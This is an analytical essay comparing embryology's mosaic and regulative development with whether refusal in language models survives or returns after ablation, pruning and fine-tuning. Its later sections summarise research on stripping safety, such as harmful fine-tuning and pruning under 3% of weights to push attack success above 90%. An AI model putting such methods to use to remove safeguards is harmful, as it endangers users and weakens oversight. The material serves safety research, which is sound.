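# Mosaic and regulative development as a comparison for safety behaviours in neural networks

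## How embryologists tested whether a cell's fate is fixed

When an early embryo loses some of its cells, the missing part stays missing in mosaic development, while in regulative development the remaining cells make up for it. A similar question arises for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. If a researcher damages part of such a network or trains it further, the refusal may be lost, or the rest of the network may restore it. The comparison is an analogy and neither field has a theory of it, so this report covers the embryology first. It does so in some detail because embryologists took a long time to learn how easily they could misread their own test.

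A fertilised egg divides by cleavage into cells called blastomeres. In many animals, an embryologist can follow a blastomere through normal development to learn which organs its descendants form, but has to disturb the embryo to learn whether the cell could have formed anything else. *Mosaic and regulative development*, a short 2006 primer by Lawrence and Levine, describes the standard test, which is to isolate a blastomere and see what it becomes. If it forms only the part it would have formed in the intact embryo, development is mosaic. If the isolated or remaining cells change their fate and restore a whole, or move towards one, development is regulative. This definition of regulative development goes back to the German embryologist Hans Driesch in 1909. Klaus Sander proposed in 1971 that any change of fate should count, even one that leads away from the normal form. Driesch's narrower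 definition is more useful for asking whether something lost comes back.

### A dead cell and a separated one

Wilhelm Roux ran the founding experiment on frog eggs and published it in 1888. His first attempts failed because eggs pricked with a fine needle either stopped developing or developed normally. He then heated the needle, pierced one cell of each two-cell embryo and left the injured cell in place. According to *Experimental Embryology* (1909), the other cell survived and went through the usual stages, but formed only half of each: half a ball of cells, half a gastrula (the stage at which the embryo folds inward to make a gut), and finally a right or left half-embryo that ended abruptly at the dead tissue. Carr (2021), in *Roux's experiment on frog eggs (1888)*, describes a cross-section with the folds of the future nervous system on only one side.

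Roux concluded that the egg contains determinants, internal factors that steer cells towards particular fates, and that cleavage distributes them among the cells. On this view, by the two-cell stage one cell already has the determinants for the left side and the other has those for the right. However, the full title of Roux's 1888 paper, which Kearl lists in translation in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, also refers to the "later development (postgeneration)" of the half embryo's missing half.

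In 1891 Driesch set out to confirm Roux's result with a cleaner method, separating the two cells and keeping both alive. According to Kearl, Driesch put about a hundred two-cell sea urchin embryos into a small glass vessel with a little sea water and shook it hard for about five minutes. Shaking too soon after the first cleavage left the embryos misshapen, but if Driesch waited too long, the second cleavage had already begun. Each batch yielded only about ten separated blastomeres, so Driesch repeated the procedure until there were about fifty and set them out two or three to a dish, and thirty of them survived the first cleavages.

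At first the isolated cells did what Roux would have predicted. Each divided as though its partner were still attached, producing half of the normal cleavage pattern. Observations that ended that evening would have suggested mosaic development. Driesch expected half larvae, but the next day he found small, complete plutei, the swimming larvae of the sea urchin.

Larvae grown from separated cells regained the normal layout but had fewer cells than normal. Counts in another sea urchin species showed that a larva grown from one of the first two cells has half the normal number, and a larva grown from one of the first four has a quarter. In many of these larvae the early gut also sat off centre, probably a trace of the half of the embryo they came from.

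In *Philosophy of Developmental Biology*, Weber explains Driesch's idea of a "harmonious equipotential system", in which every part has the same potential as every other part and as the whole. Driesch wrote the fate *S* of any part as *S* = *f*(*a*, *g*, *E*), where *a* is the part's position, *g* is the size of the system, and *E* is a further factor that turns position and size into a fate. Driesch argued that *E* could not be a mechanism, because each part can act as the whole. Every part would therefore have to contain the complete machine, and he held that no machine contains itself in all its parts. He called *E* entelechy and took it to be immaterial. Weber accepts that the argument is valid but disputes its premises. He also credits Driesch with finding a real problem and inspiring the later theory of positional information, which holds that a cell's fate depends on its position.

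Driesch saw two possible reasons why his result clashed with Roux's. Frogs and sea urchins might differ, or the dead cell, still attached to the living one, might have held it back. Kearl reports that in 1910 Jesse McClendon repeated Driesch's experiment on frog embryos and got Driesch's result. So a frog cell can regulate, and Weber likewise attributes Roux's half embryos to the dead cells that stayed attached. Kearl infers from McClendon's repeat that the two animals are not relevantly different. But a century after Driesch, an embryologist ran Roux's design on sea urchins, inactivating one cell and leaving it in place, and the living cell still developed as a separated one does. This suggests that the animals do differ in how an attached, inactive cell affects its neighbour, since the effect is large in frogs and apparently absent in sea urchins. In any experiment where a researcher silences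 a part and leaves it in the system, including experiments on neural networks, the silenced part may likewise affect how the rest behaves.

Roux never accepted Driesch's interpretation. He replied that shaking injures cells, and that an injured cell needs some way to heal, so each cell must also have a predetermined plan for building a whole organism. Roux was partly trying to rescue a failing theory, but he had a fair point. A whole larva grown from one cell shows what that cell can do after damage, but not how it would have acquired its fate in an embryo that had not been shaken.

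### The embryo that stays in pieces

Ascidians, or sea squirts, gave the opposite result, though for a decade most embryologists believed otherwise. The ascidian larva looks like a tadpole. A stiffening rod, the notochord, runs along its tail, with three rows of muscle cells on either side. In 1887 Laurent Chabry, a medical student, destroyed individual ascidian cells with a needle. In one case that Lawrence and Levine pick out, he destroyed a particular pair of cells at the eight-cell stage, now called B4.1, and the remaining cells formed a partial tadpole without tail muscle. When he cultured that pair alone, it formed only tail muscle. Then Driesch in 1895 and Henry Crampton in 1897 reported growing whole larvae from isolated ascidian cells, and most embryologists came to agree with them.

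Conklin (1905), in *Mosaic Development in Ascidian Eggs*, doubted that any early cell could form a whole larva, because of how the egg looked. In the species Conklin mainly used, *Styela partita*, the egg contains at least five visibly different materials before it first divides. A deep yellow material ends up in the tail muscles, and a light grey one ends up in the notochord and nervous system. If any early cell could form a whole larva, either these materials all had the same potential or a cell could regenerate a missing material from a trace. Conklin tested this at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1904 by squirting thousands of eggs through a pipette or shaking them in a vial, which injured some of the blastomeres (early cells) and left others unharmed. The injured cells never divided again, but they stayed whole and kept their colour, so Conklin could tell exactly which cells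 in each embryo had stopped developing.

| Cells that survived | What formed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right or left half | Head, tail, a notochord with half the usual cells, muscle along one side | Muscle and other paired organs of the opposite side |
| Front half | Cells of the nerve plate, loose notochord cells, often gut and skin cells | Muscle, tail |
| Back half | Muscle, mesenchyme (loose tissue of the trunk), a double row of tail endoderm cells | Notochord, nerve plate, head, tail |
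| Three of the first four cells | A nearly complete larva | The parts that belonged to the lost cell |

The larvae described as whole were actually half larvae, so neither of Conklin's two guesses was needed. The surviving cells close over the wound, and the rounded half larva, with a head and a tail, looks much like a small complete one. Conklin complained that neither Driesch nor Crampton had tried to show that a larva from the right half of the egg has the organs of the left side, which was "the whole question at issue". In *Styela*, the muscle cells are bright yellow, so it was easy to see that they lay on only one side of the larva.

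Conklin did see something like repair in the oldest half larvae, where a few muscle cells had crept around the end of the notochord to the bare side. Conklin thought these were existing cells that had moved, and that they had neither multiplied nor changed in what they could become. Adult sea squirts, however, regenerate extremely well. *Ciona* regrows its brain and siphons, and *Clavellina* regrows almost anything. Conklin offered two reasons why the embryo might not. Losing one of the first two cells amounts to losing half the body, a far larger injury than anyone had inflicted on an adult. The embryo also has very little time, since it becomes a larva in about twelve hours and usually starts turning into an adult within twelve more. Conklin thought that with a longer larval life, a right or left half might fill in its missing side, but that a front half would never make muscle however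 long it lived.

Like Roux, Conklin had left the injured cells in place, because the egg's tough membrane made them nearly impossible to remove. Conklin argued that this could not matter. An inert neighbour might stop the wound from closing, but the wound did close, and Conklin found it inconceivable that a damaged cell could prevent yellow material from forming anything except muscle. The frog results had shown that such an argument needed an experimental test, which Berrill reported in 1932 in *The Mosaic Development of the Ascidian Egg*. Berrill dissolved the membranes with the enzyme that ascidian tadpoles use to hatch, or with diluted stomach juice from crabs and lobsters, and then separated the naked blastomeres by pouring the water from one vessel to another several times. A cell from the two-cell stage always gave a half embryo, with twenty notochord cells instead of forty, and none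 developed towards a small whole larva. The dead neighbour had therefore caused the half embryos in the frog but not in the ascidian.

The remaining dissenter, Giuseppe Reverberi, had squeezed part of the contents out of *Ciona* eggs, still obtained apparently perfect tadpoles, and concluded that ascidians are regulative. Berrill did not dispute the tadpoles' condition, but argued that Reverberi could not know which region of the egg he had removed, and that the two larvae in the published drawings were so near full size that only a small piece could have been lost. Berrill's argument is reasonable for those two larvae, though it relies on drawings.

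### Where the cut runs

Conklin proposed that whether a single early cell grows into a whole embryo or a half depends on how the cleavage planes run relative to the materials in the egg. In ascidians the first cleavage always bisects every material, and the second separates the front materials from the back ones. In the frog the first cleavage may lie along the future midline or at an angle to it, and Albert Brachet had shown in 1904 that the character of an embryo grown from one frog cell depends on that angle. Conklin saw that his explanation could not be complete, because each of the first two ascidian cells contains half of every material and still makes only half a larva.

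In sea urchin experiments, the result depended heavily on the direction of the cut. The egg has a top and a bottom, called the animal and vegetal poles, and the first two cleavages both run vertically from one to the other. Each cell that Driesch separated therefore received a full slice from top to bottom. The Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius cut horizontally instead. Waddington (1956), in *Principles of Embryology*, describes how Hörstadius separated embryos of 32 or 64 cells into five layers: two animal layers, two vegetal layers below them, and a cluster of tiny cells called micromeres at the bottom.

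Isolated layers rarely made whole larvae. Each developed roughly according to its normal fate, "only more so", in Waddington's phrase. The top layer made a larva without a gut, and the tuft of long cilia normally found at the animal pole spread over nearly the whole surface. The lower vegetal layer made a gut so large that it often stuck out of the body. The upper vegetal layer developed inconsistently, and in a few cases it made a fairly normal pluteus larva. Micromeres on their own did not develop into anything.

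Hörstadius then combined layers that do not normally touch. An animal half alone makes a ciliated ball and later a larva with no gut, but with four micromeres added, tiny as they are, it makes a nearly normal larva with a gut. The top layer needed about four micromeres to develop normally, while the layer beneath it needed two and became too vegetal with more. For the upper vegetal layer, even one was usually too many. Hörstadius proposed that there are two opposed gradients, one strongest at each pole, and that their balance at any level decides what forms there. The results varied a good deal, and Waddington thought they also showed that an unbalanced combination tends to drift back towards the normal balance.

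The sea urchin embryo is regulative when cut lengthwise but much closer to a mosaic when cut crosswise. Waddington judged that this left standing Driesch's first conclusion, that the first two cleavages do not separate parts with settled fates, but not the stronger claim that every part of the egg is like every other. The lengthwise result also cannot be assumed for every sea urchin. In *The dorsoventral axis is specified prior to first cleavage*, Henry, Wray and Raff (1990) studied *Heliocidaris erythrogramma*, which develops directly, without a pluteus. In this species, the first cleavage normally runs between the future back and the future belly, and isolated cells show that the back-to-belly axis exists by the two-cell stage.

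### Specified and determined

Later embryologists distinguished two stages in the fixing of a cell's fate, specification and determination, and defined each by a test. JoVE's *Determination*, a teaching text, gives the usual version. A piece of early embryo is specified if it forms what it would have formed in the embryo when cultured in neutral surroundings, such as a dish of simple medium. The same kind of piece is determined if it still does so in surroundings that favour some other fate, such as a different region of an embryo. Specification comes before determination, and both come before the cell takes on its mature form.

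The cells in Hörstadius's animal halves are specified but not determined. Alone in sea water, the halves form a larva without a gut, roughly as expected of animal cells. When they are placed next to micromeres, some of the same cells become gut.

Roux, Driesch, Chabry, Conklin and Berrill all tested specification in this sense, because they removed a cell's neighbours without substituting others that might redirect its fate. Conklin wrote that the yellow material apparently has no power to produce anything except muscle, but the experiments supported only the weaker claim that it produces nothing else when left to itself.

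### A determinant and the signal that overrides it

Nearly a century later, Hiroki Nishida and colleagues found the determinant of ascidian muscle, a transcription factor (a protein that turns genes on or off) called Macho-1. Conklin had thought the yellow pigment might mark the location of such a determinant, but never that the pigment itself made muscle. According to Lawrence and Levine, the mother places Macho-1 messenger RNA in the egg, and the B4.1 pair of cells inherits it at the eight-cell stage. These cells make the protein over the next two cell cycles. At the 32-cell stage, Macho-1 switches on the gene *Tbx6*, whose product activates *MyoD*, which is required for muscle to form, and *Snail*, which prevents the cells from becoming notochord. *Regulation and evolution of muscle development in tunicates* reports that this lineage produces fourteen muscle cells on each side of the tail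 in every solitary species studied.

Up to this point, this is a textbook case of mosaic development. After the next division, however, some of the cells touch the future gut, which secretes a short-range signal called fibroblast growth factor 9 (FGF9). Those cells become mesenchyme, although Macho-1 had started them towards muscle. When experimenters block FGF9, all of them become muscle. So muscle is the default in this lineage, and the signal overrides it in a subset of cells. The signal's effect depends in turn on the determinant, since cells further forward, which lack Macho-1, respond to FGF by becoming notochord.

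Isolation experiments can reveal that a cell depends on a signal only if they separate the cell from the signal's source. Half a century of these experiments probably missed this dependence because they didn't make that separation. By Conklin's own inventory, the cells at the back of the embryo that give rise to muscle and mesenchyme also give rise to some endoderm, the tissue of the gut. An experimenter who isolates the whole group therefore probably takes a source of the signal along with its targets. The signalling then continues inside the fragment, and every cell makes what it would have made in the intact embryo.

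### Whether to keep the two words

Lawrence and Levine use the ascidian as one of several examples against dividing embryos into mosaic and regulative types. They note that textbooks described insect embryos as mosaic for much of the twentieth century, although Friedrich Seidel had clear evidence of regulation in insects by the 1920s. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has the same cell divisions in the same order in every individual, which persuaded many biologists that its cells follow an internal programme, but later work found many interactions between the cells. Embryos classed as regulative also have mosaic features. The frog egg contains localised determinants, which help to set up Spemann's organiser, the region that made frogs and newts famous as examples of cells responding to signals from their neighbours. In some mouse embryos the cells already differ at the four-cell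 stage, and only those from the animal half of the egg can form everything. Lawrence and Levine conclude that all embryos use both localised determinants and signals between cells, and they recommend retiring the terms "mosaic" and "regulative".

This is a strong argument against sorting animals into two groups. It is weaker against using "mosaic" and "regulative" to describe one result, for one cell at a stated stage after a stated cut. The discovery of FGF9 doesn't change the fact that Berrill's ascidian cells formed halves and Driesch's sea urchin cells formed wholes. Lawrence and Levine themselves accept that the mosaic idea captures important principles.

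More recently, *Marr's Three Levels for Embryonic Development* (Brückner and Tkačik, 2026) proposes replacing these categories with a scale. The scale runs from purely instructed patterning, where signals from outside the tissue assign fates, to self-organised patterning, where cells produce a pattern by interacting. The fruit fly is near the instructed end because gradients of maternal protein set its first pattern, though it later self-organises under their guidance. Early mammals are towards the other end. Brückner and Tkačik say that early mammalian cells look alike until the eight-cell stage and then become polarised without any external cue, possibly by amplifying small random differences. This is hard to reconcile with the mouse results that Lawrence and Levine report, unless the early differences are weak biases that later events can overrule. The scale also measures something slightly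 different from the old test, because it concerns where the information for a pattern comes from. A cell instructed by a maternal gradient might or might not keep its fate in a dish.

Song and Villoutreix (2025), in *Assessing the relative contributions of mosaic and regulatory developmental modes*, keep the terms "mosaic" and "regulative" but treat them as quantities to measure in the worm *C. elegans*. They first explain why a cell's reproducible fate doesn't prove that its lineage determines it, an inference that misled earlier biologists. If every worm has the same cell lineage, then every cell also has the same neighbours in every worm, so a reproducible fate could come from either. To separate the two, Song and Villoutreix combined published records of each cell's position with measurements of 266 transcription factors in each cell. The position records cover roughly the first four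 hours of tracking, by the end of which the embryo has 380 cells.

Song and Villoutreix then compare pairs of cells using three distances. Lineage distance is the number of steps between two cells on the family tree. Expression distance is one minus the correlation between their transcription factor profiles. Context distance is the same measure applied to the average profiles of each cell's immediate neighbours. Close relatives should have similar expression if development is mosaic, and cells with similar neighbourhoods should if it is regulative. The raw correlations with expression distance are 0.49 for lineage and 0.59 for context, but they do little to separate the two effects because sister cells start out side by side and share neighbours. The researchers therefore compute the lineage correlation only among pairs with about the same context distance, and the context correlation only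 among pairs with the same lineage distance.

Each set of correlations goes up against a set from shuffled data, in which expression profiles sit on random cells. The score is

*W* = (*U*<sub>data</sub> − *U*<sub>random</sub>) / (*n*<sub>data</sub> × *n*<sub>random</sub>)

Here *U*<sub>data</sub> is the number of pairs of one real and one shuffled correlation in which the real one is larger, *U*<sub>random</sub> is the number in which the shuffled one is larger, and the two *n* are the numbers of real and shuffled correlations. *W* is 1 if the real correlation is always larger, −1 if it is always smaller, and near 0 if lineage (for the mosaic score) or context (for the regulative score) is unrelated to expression. As a check, Song and Villoutreix simulated an embryo in which expression depends only on ancestry, and found a high mosaic score and a low regulative score.

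In the real worm, the mosaic score is high in every tissue for most of the period. The regulative score rises after about 86 minutes in the lineages that lead to neurons, 89 in skin, 125 in the pharynx (the worm's feeding organ) and 170 in muscle, but never becomes significant in the intestine. Skin is the only tissue that shifts from mosaic towards regulative development. Its mosaic score falls after about 199 minutes while its regulative score stays high. For example, two cells that descend from different daughters of the egg's first division end up in different regions of the embryo, yet both become skin, and their expression converges at around the time their neighbourhoods become alike.

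The two scores do not add up to a constant, so both can be high at once, as one would expect if Lawrence and Levine are right that embryos use both mechanisms. The measurement therefore casts doubt on their conclusion more than on their evidence, because it suggests that the distinction is still useful when applied to a tissue at a time rather than to a species. However, as Song and Villoutreix acknowledge, a high regulative score has two possible explanations. Similar neighbours might induce similar fates, or similar cells might sort themselves by moving until they have similar neighbours. In skin, the score keeps rising after cells have stopped dividing and are only changing places, which points to sorting.

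This method does not disturb the embryo, which makes it useful once there are hundreds of cells and cutting becomes impractical. But because the cells stay together, neither score shows what a cell would do alone. Isolating the cell is still the only way to test that. When embryologists separate the first two cells of *C. elegans*, P1 makes all the kinds of cell it would normally make, but AB makes only some of them.

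## The same tests applied to a language model

Running a test like Driesch's or Conklin's on a language model requires parts to alter one at a time and a behaviour to score. Both exist, but neither exactly matches its counterpart in the embryo.

### Parts of the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A run is one pass through the network and yields one token.

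Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own residual stream, a running list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each component in a layer reads the stream and adds its output back to it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

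A layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head brings in information from earlier in the text. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), it gives each position a weight, gathers information accordingly and adds it to the current token's stream. The neurons belong to a block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as

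*h*<sub>next</sub> = *h* + *A*(*h*) + *M*(*h* + *A*(*h*))

where *h* is the residual stream entering the layer, *A* is the combined output of its attention heads and *M* is the output of its MLP. Since each layer only adds to the stream, losing one contribution leaves the others in the sum, although later layers may respond differently to the changed total. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many safety experiments use, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons.

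Weights are the stored numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the values the model computes during a run. A component is any part that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a neuron, a head, a layer, a weight or a direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the residual stream. The refusal direction is the one along which prompts the model refuses differ from prompts it answers.

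### Training and damage

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for its post-training, less than 1% as many. The difference in training time was smaller. For the larger version of the model, pretraining and two shorter stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

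Researchers damage a trained model in three main ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution while the model runs, without changing the weights, so the effect ends when the experimenter turns it off. Pruning permanently sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small set of examples, and can change weights throughout the network. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, while harmful fine-tuning uses examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

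### Scoring refusal

The usual score for lost refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. A judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, decides which replies count as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies often can't be compared, because the studies differ in their judges, their prompts and how they count a success. For instance, some sample one reply to each prompt, while others sample many and score the one that looks most harmful. A change within one study, using the same judge and prompts, is much safer to interpret.

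The refusal rate can't be calculated by subtracting the attack success rate from 100%, because a safe reply need not contain a refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts both for explicit refusal and for safety, and the two scores disagreed on 9,653 of them. In 92% of the disagreements, the reply contained no recognisable refusal but the safety judge rated it safe. A reply can also open with a refusal and then turn harmful. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found this in 22 of the 32 cases where a fine-tuned model had at least a 90% chance of starting with a refusal. A judge that reads only the opening words would miss the harm in all 22.

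A damaged model may also refuse everything. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that such a model passes every safety measure in its experiments, even though it does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Any claim that refusal has survived or returned therefore needs a second score showing how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

### Four claims in one word

Calling a safety behaviour "mosaic" could mean any of four things:

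- The behaviour is local, so a small share of the components produces it.
- It is fixed early, so the components that produce it stay the same from some early point in training.
- Its components work without help from the rest of the network.
- Nothing restores it after damage.

Roux's theory of the frog egg combined location, early fixing and independence. It did not clearly include permanence, since Roux also wrote of the missing half developing later. Driesch's definition of regulative development is mainly about restoration. In a network, location, early fixing, independence and permanence can occur separately.

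In a hypothetical network, one attention head in layer 12 supplies the whole signal for refusal. When a researcher prunes that head, refusal falls from 98% to 20%, and no other component compensates. Fifty steps of ordinary training then bring refusal back to 95% by strengthening a similar head in layer 14. Because refusal is local but quickly restored, whether a researcher calls it mosaic or regulative depends on whether they test only right after the pruning or only after the training.

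In another imaginary network, ten thousand neurons spread over every layer each add a little to refusal. Ablating any hundred of them lowers refusal by less than a point. This is spare capacity rather than compensation, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and there are enough of them to keep refusal almost unchanged. If the researcher prunes half of the ten thousand, refusal disappears, and further training on ordinary data never brings it back, even though it was spread across the network. To show compensation, the researcher would have to measure the surviving components and find that their outputs had changed.

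A behaviour can also be early and local without being independent. Suppose a few neurons start distinguishing harmful from harmless text early in pretraining and keep doing so to the end, but the model refuses only after post-training has adjusted a dozen attention heads to respond to them. Those neurons can't produce refusal alone, just as the ascidian determinant Macho-1 leads to mesenchyme only in cells that also receive a signal from the future gut.

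### Three timescales of recovery

The fastest recovery, called self-repair, happens within a single run. If a researcher ablates a component in layer 12, the layers above it receive an altered residual stream, and some of their components may produce different outputs that offset the loss. The model doesn't store this change, so it has to happen again in every run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed for self-repair in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* when they searched for neurons that drive refusal. They silenced the neurons they had found and searched again, for up to three rounds, to catch backups that a single search would miss.

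A model can also recover later in the same response. Each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next one, so a reply that starts badly can change course while the weights stay the same and the disturbance continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic at every token. In 3.8% of replies, the model explicitly started again and gave a better answer. The experiment tested whether the model stayed on topic, so it shows that recovery within a response is possible but not that refusal recovers this way.

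The slowest form of recovery is relearning, in which further training restores a behaviour. It is the only form that changes the weights and so leaves the model different in later conversations.

Regulation in an embryo resembles relearning in that it takes time and leaves lasting changes. Driesch's separated cells, for example, became small larvae by the next day. Regulation also resembles self-repair, because nobody has to supply examples of the right result.

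### Matching the tests

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) likens the study of how abilities form during training to embryology. The table below extends the likeness by matching individual tests. The pairings are all loose analogies drawn for this comparison, not an established method.

| Test on an embryo | Nearest test on a network | Main mismatch |
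|---|---|---|
| Isolate a blastomere | Run a component without most of the network, or transplant its activations into another model | A component needs a network around it, and its activations depend on other components |
| Kill a cell and leave it in place | Replace a component's activation with zero or with its average | Neither value clearly corresponds to a dead cell |
| Culture cells in neutral surroundings | Benign fine-tuning | Training alters the component itself and may favour compliance |
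| Place cells where another fate is favoured | Harmful fine-tuning | Training pushes directly on the behaviour until it changes |

Isolation has the weakest match, because a neuron computes nothing useful without an input and something that uses its output. Researchers can approximate the test by extracting a small submodel for one task, as in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), but a submodel is still many components working together.

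Researchers can also transplant activations. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of about 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of each network's total, from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. The recipient then reached over 90% of the trained model's safety score. Kendiukhov describes such transplants as tests of whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablations as tests of whether it is necessary. However, the whole donor network helped to compute the copied activations. The transplant is therefore like isolating an ascidian's future mesenchyme cells together with the gut cells that signal to them. It shows that the activations are enough to make the other model safer, but not that the neurons could produce them without the donor.

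Ablation is a closer match for killing a cell in place, though the researcher has to choose what replaces the component's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several options, including zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, mean ablation, which uses its average over many inputs, and resample ablation, which uses the output for another input drawn at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a neuron's output is normally close to 5, setting it to zero sends later layers a signal they may never have received in training. Those layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function, much as Roux's dead frog cell disturbed its living neighbour.

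Replacing a neuron's activation with its average avoids some of this, but the result depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. Li and colleagues used harmless requests, so their ablation approximates the neuron's activation when a request looks safe. This is a good test of whether the neuron signals to the model that a request is harmful, but it is closer to swapping one cell for another of a known type than to removing a cell.

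The tests of specification and determination fit less well. An embryonic cell in a dish continues to develop on its own, but a network doesn't change without training. Fine-tuning supplies the change, but it also acts on the component being tested. Even benign fine-tuning is probably not neutral. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines benign data as containing no harmful content and no examples of refusal. Training only on requests with helpful answers may favour compliance. If refusal survives this training, one could loosely call it specified. Its loss would be harder to interpret, because the data may have trained the model away from refusing.

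By the same analogy, a refusal that survives harmful fine-tuning is determined, but the term is useful for a network only if the amount and kind of training are stated. Hörstadius's micromeres could only send signals to other cells, whose own machinery controlled the response. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's machinery directly, and enough of it could presumably make almost any model comply.

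### How much comes back, and how cheaply

The recovery fraction is the share of a loss that is later regained:

*R* = (recovered − damaged) / (original − damaged)

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, then 20% after damage and 80% after further training. The model lost 78 percentage points and regained 60, so *R* = 60/78, or about 0.77. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The formula also works for attack success rates. Damage raises these rates, so the numerator and denominator are both negative and the signs cancel. *R* becomes unreliable when the damage is small. If refusal fell only from 98% to 96%, a chance difference of one point would change *R* by 0.5.

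Tian and colleagues report such a figure for a defence that they built into fine-tuning. One model's probability of starting with a refusal was 0.86 originally, 0.05 after harmful fine-tuning without the defence, and 0.59 after fine-tuning with it. They divide the difference between the two fine-tuned models (0.54) by the drop without the defence (0.81) and call the result, 67%, the recovered fraction. But the defended model was never in the damaged state, so the figure measures how much loss the defence prevented. An embryologist would also distinguish an embryo that replaced a lost part from one that never lost it.

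The recovery fraction also leaves out how much training the recovery took. Savings, a measure from Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 memory research, is the reduction in training needed to learn something a second time. If a behaviour takes 200 training steps to teach from scratch and 50 to restore, the savings are 150 steps, or 75%. Large savings suggest that something useful survived the damage, even if the behaviour had vanished.

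They suggest this only if the comparison is fair, because a model might relearn quickly just from being familiar with the subject. Zhou (2026) controlled for this in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* with 576 invented facts, such as which element belongs to an imaginary "Myrorak". One version of a small model learned a fact. A control version saw the same name and the same answer equally often, but never together. Both trained on a stream of other facts until the first had forgotten most of what it knew, and then both learned the original fact. The version that had known it needed about 0.7 fewer steps than the control, or roughly 18% of the four or so steps that a completely new fact required.

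This effect is small. The forgetting was also incomplete, so the first version began relearning with a head start, but the advantage remained when Zhou adjusted for that. A test of refusal would need a similar control, ideally a model given the same training without ever being taught to refuse. A model that has only been pretrained is a rough substitute, because it also lacks the rest of post-training.

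### Rebuilt or only masked

Suppose again that the refusal rate falls from 98% to 20% after damage and recovers to 80% after training. The damage may have destroyed the components that produced refusal, in which case training built replacements. Or those components may have kept working while a stronger push towards compliance overrode them, in which case training weakened that push. Both cases would produce the same three scores. Only the first resembles regulative development, because in the second no components were lost.

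The second possibility is realistic. Tian and colleagues studied models that answered nearly all harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning, and could still tell harmful from harmless requests by reading the models' activations. This shows that the information was still there, but not that the original mechanism was intact, because they trained a new classifier for each model.

Guo and colleagues restored much of the refusal without changing the model's weights, so nothing had been rebuilt. Benign fine-tuning had raised one model's attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%. When the researchers made each reply begin with a fixed apology, the rate fell to 2.1%, a recovery fraction of 0.96. In a second version of the model, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, a fraction of 0.59. Guo and colleagues infer that the model's internal representations of harm survived. That is plausible, but a refusal is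 a likely continuation of an apology, and even a model with no representation of harm might produce one. If the same apology made the model refuse harmless requests just as often, the result would be weak evidence about what had survived.

Conklin faced a similar problem with half larvae that had rounded off and looked whole, and solved it by checking which side the yellow muscle cells were on. For a network, a researcher could ablate the original refusal components again after the recovery. If refusal fails again, the model still depends on them. If refusal persists, other components are probably producing it, provided the researcher has ruled out self-repair within the run. Pruning is a cleaner test if the pruned weights stay at zero during later training, because any refusal that returns must then come from the rest of the network.

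## Whether refusal sits in a few components

Three kinds of experimental result can support the claim that refusal is local. A set of components is necessary if refusal stops when researchers remove the set. It is sufficient if it causes refusal where there would otherwise be none, or with the rest of the network switched off. It has a definite location if repeated searches find the same set. The B4.1 cells meet all three conditions for the ascidian's tail muscle. Most studies of refusal test only one or two.

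### Pruning a few per cent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusal but not for much else. They used the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each weight, they estimated how much removing it would affect refusals of harmful requests and, separately, answers to ordinary instructions. They then pruned weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary answers.

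Wei and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% by pruning under 3% of the weights. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability was 0.58 before pruning and stayed above 0.5 afterwards. They also treated each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, which they call ranks, and removed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%. In one case this left accuracy at 0.58, while attack success reached 71% in ordinary use and over 90% in two tests designed to provoke harmful answers.

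These results depended on sparing the weights that ordinary answers need. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that ranked highest for refusal without sparing these, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Much of what supports refusal therefore also supports general language ability, and the 3% is only the part that pruning can separate. That 3% is also scattered across the network rather than confined to a small region, because the method ranks weights within each row of each matrix.

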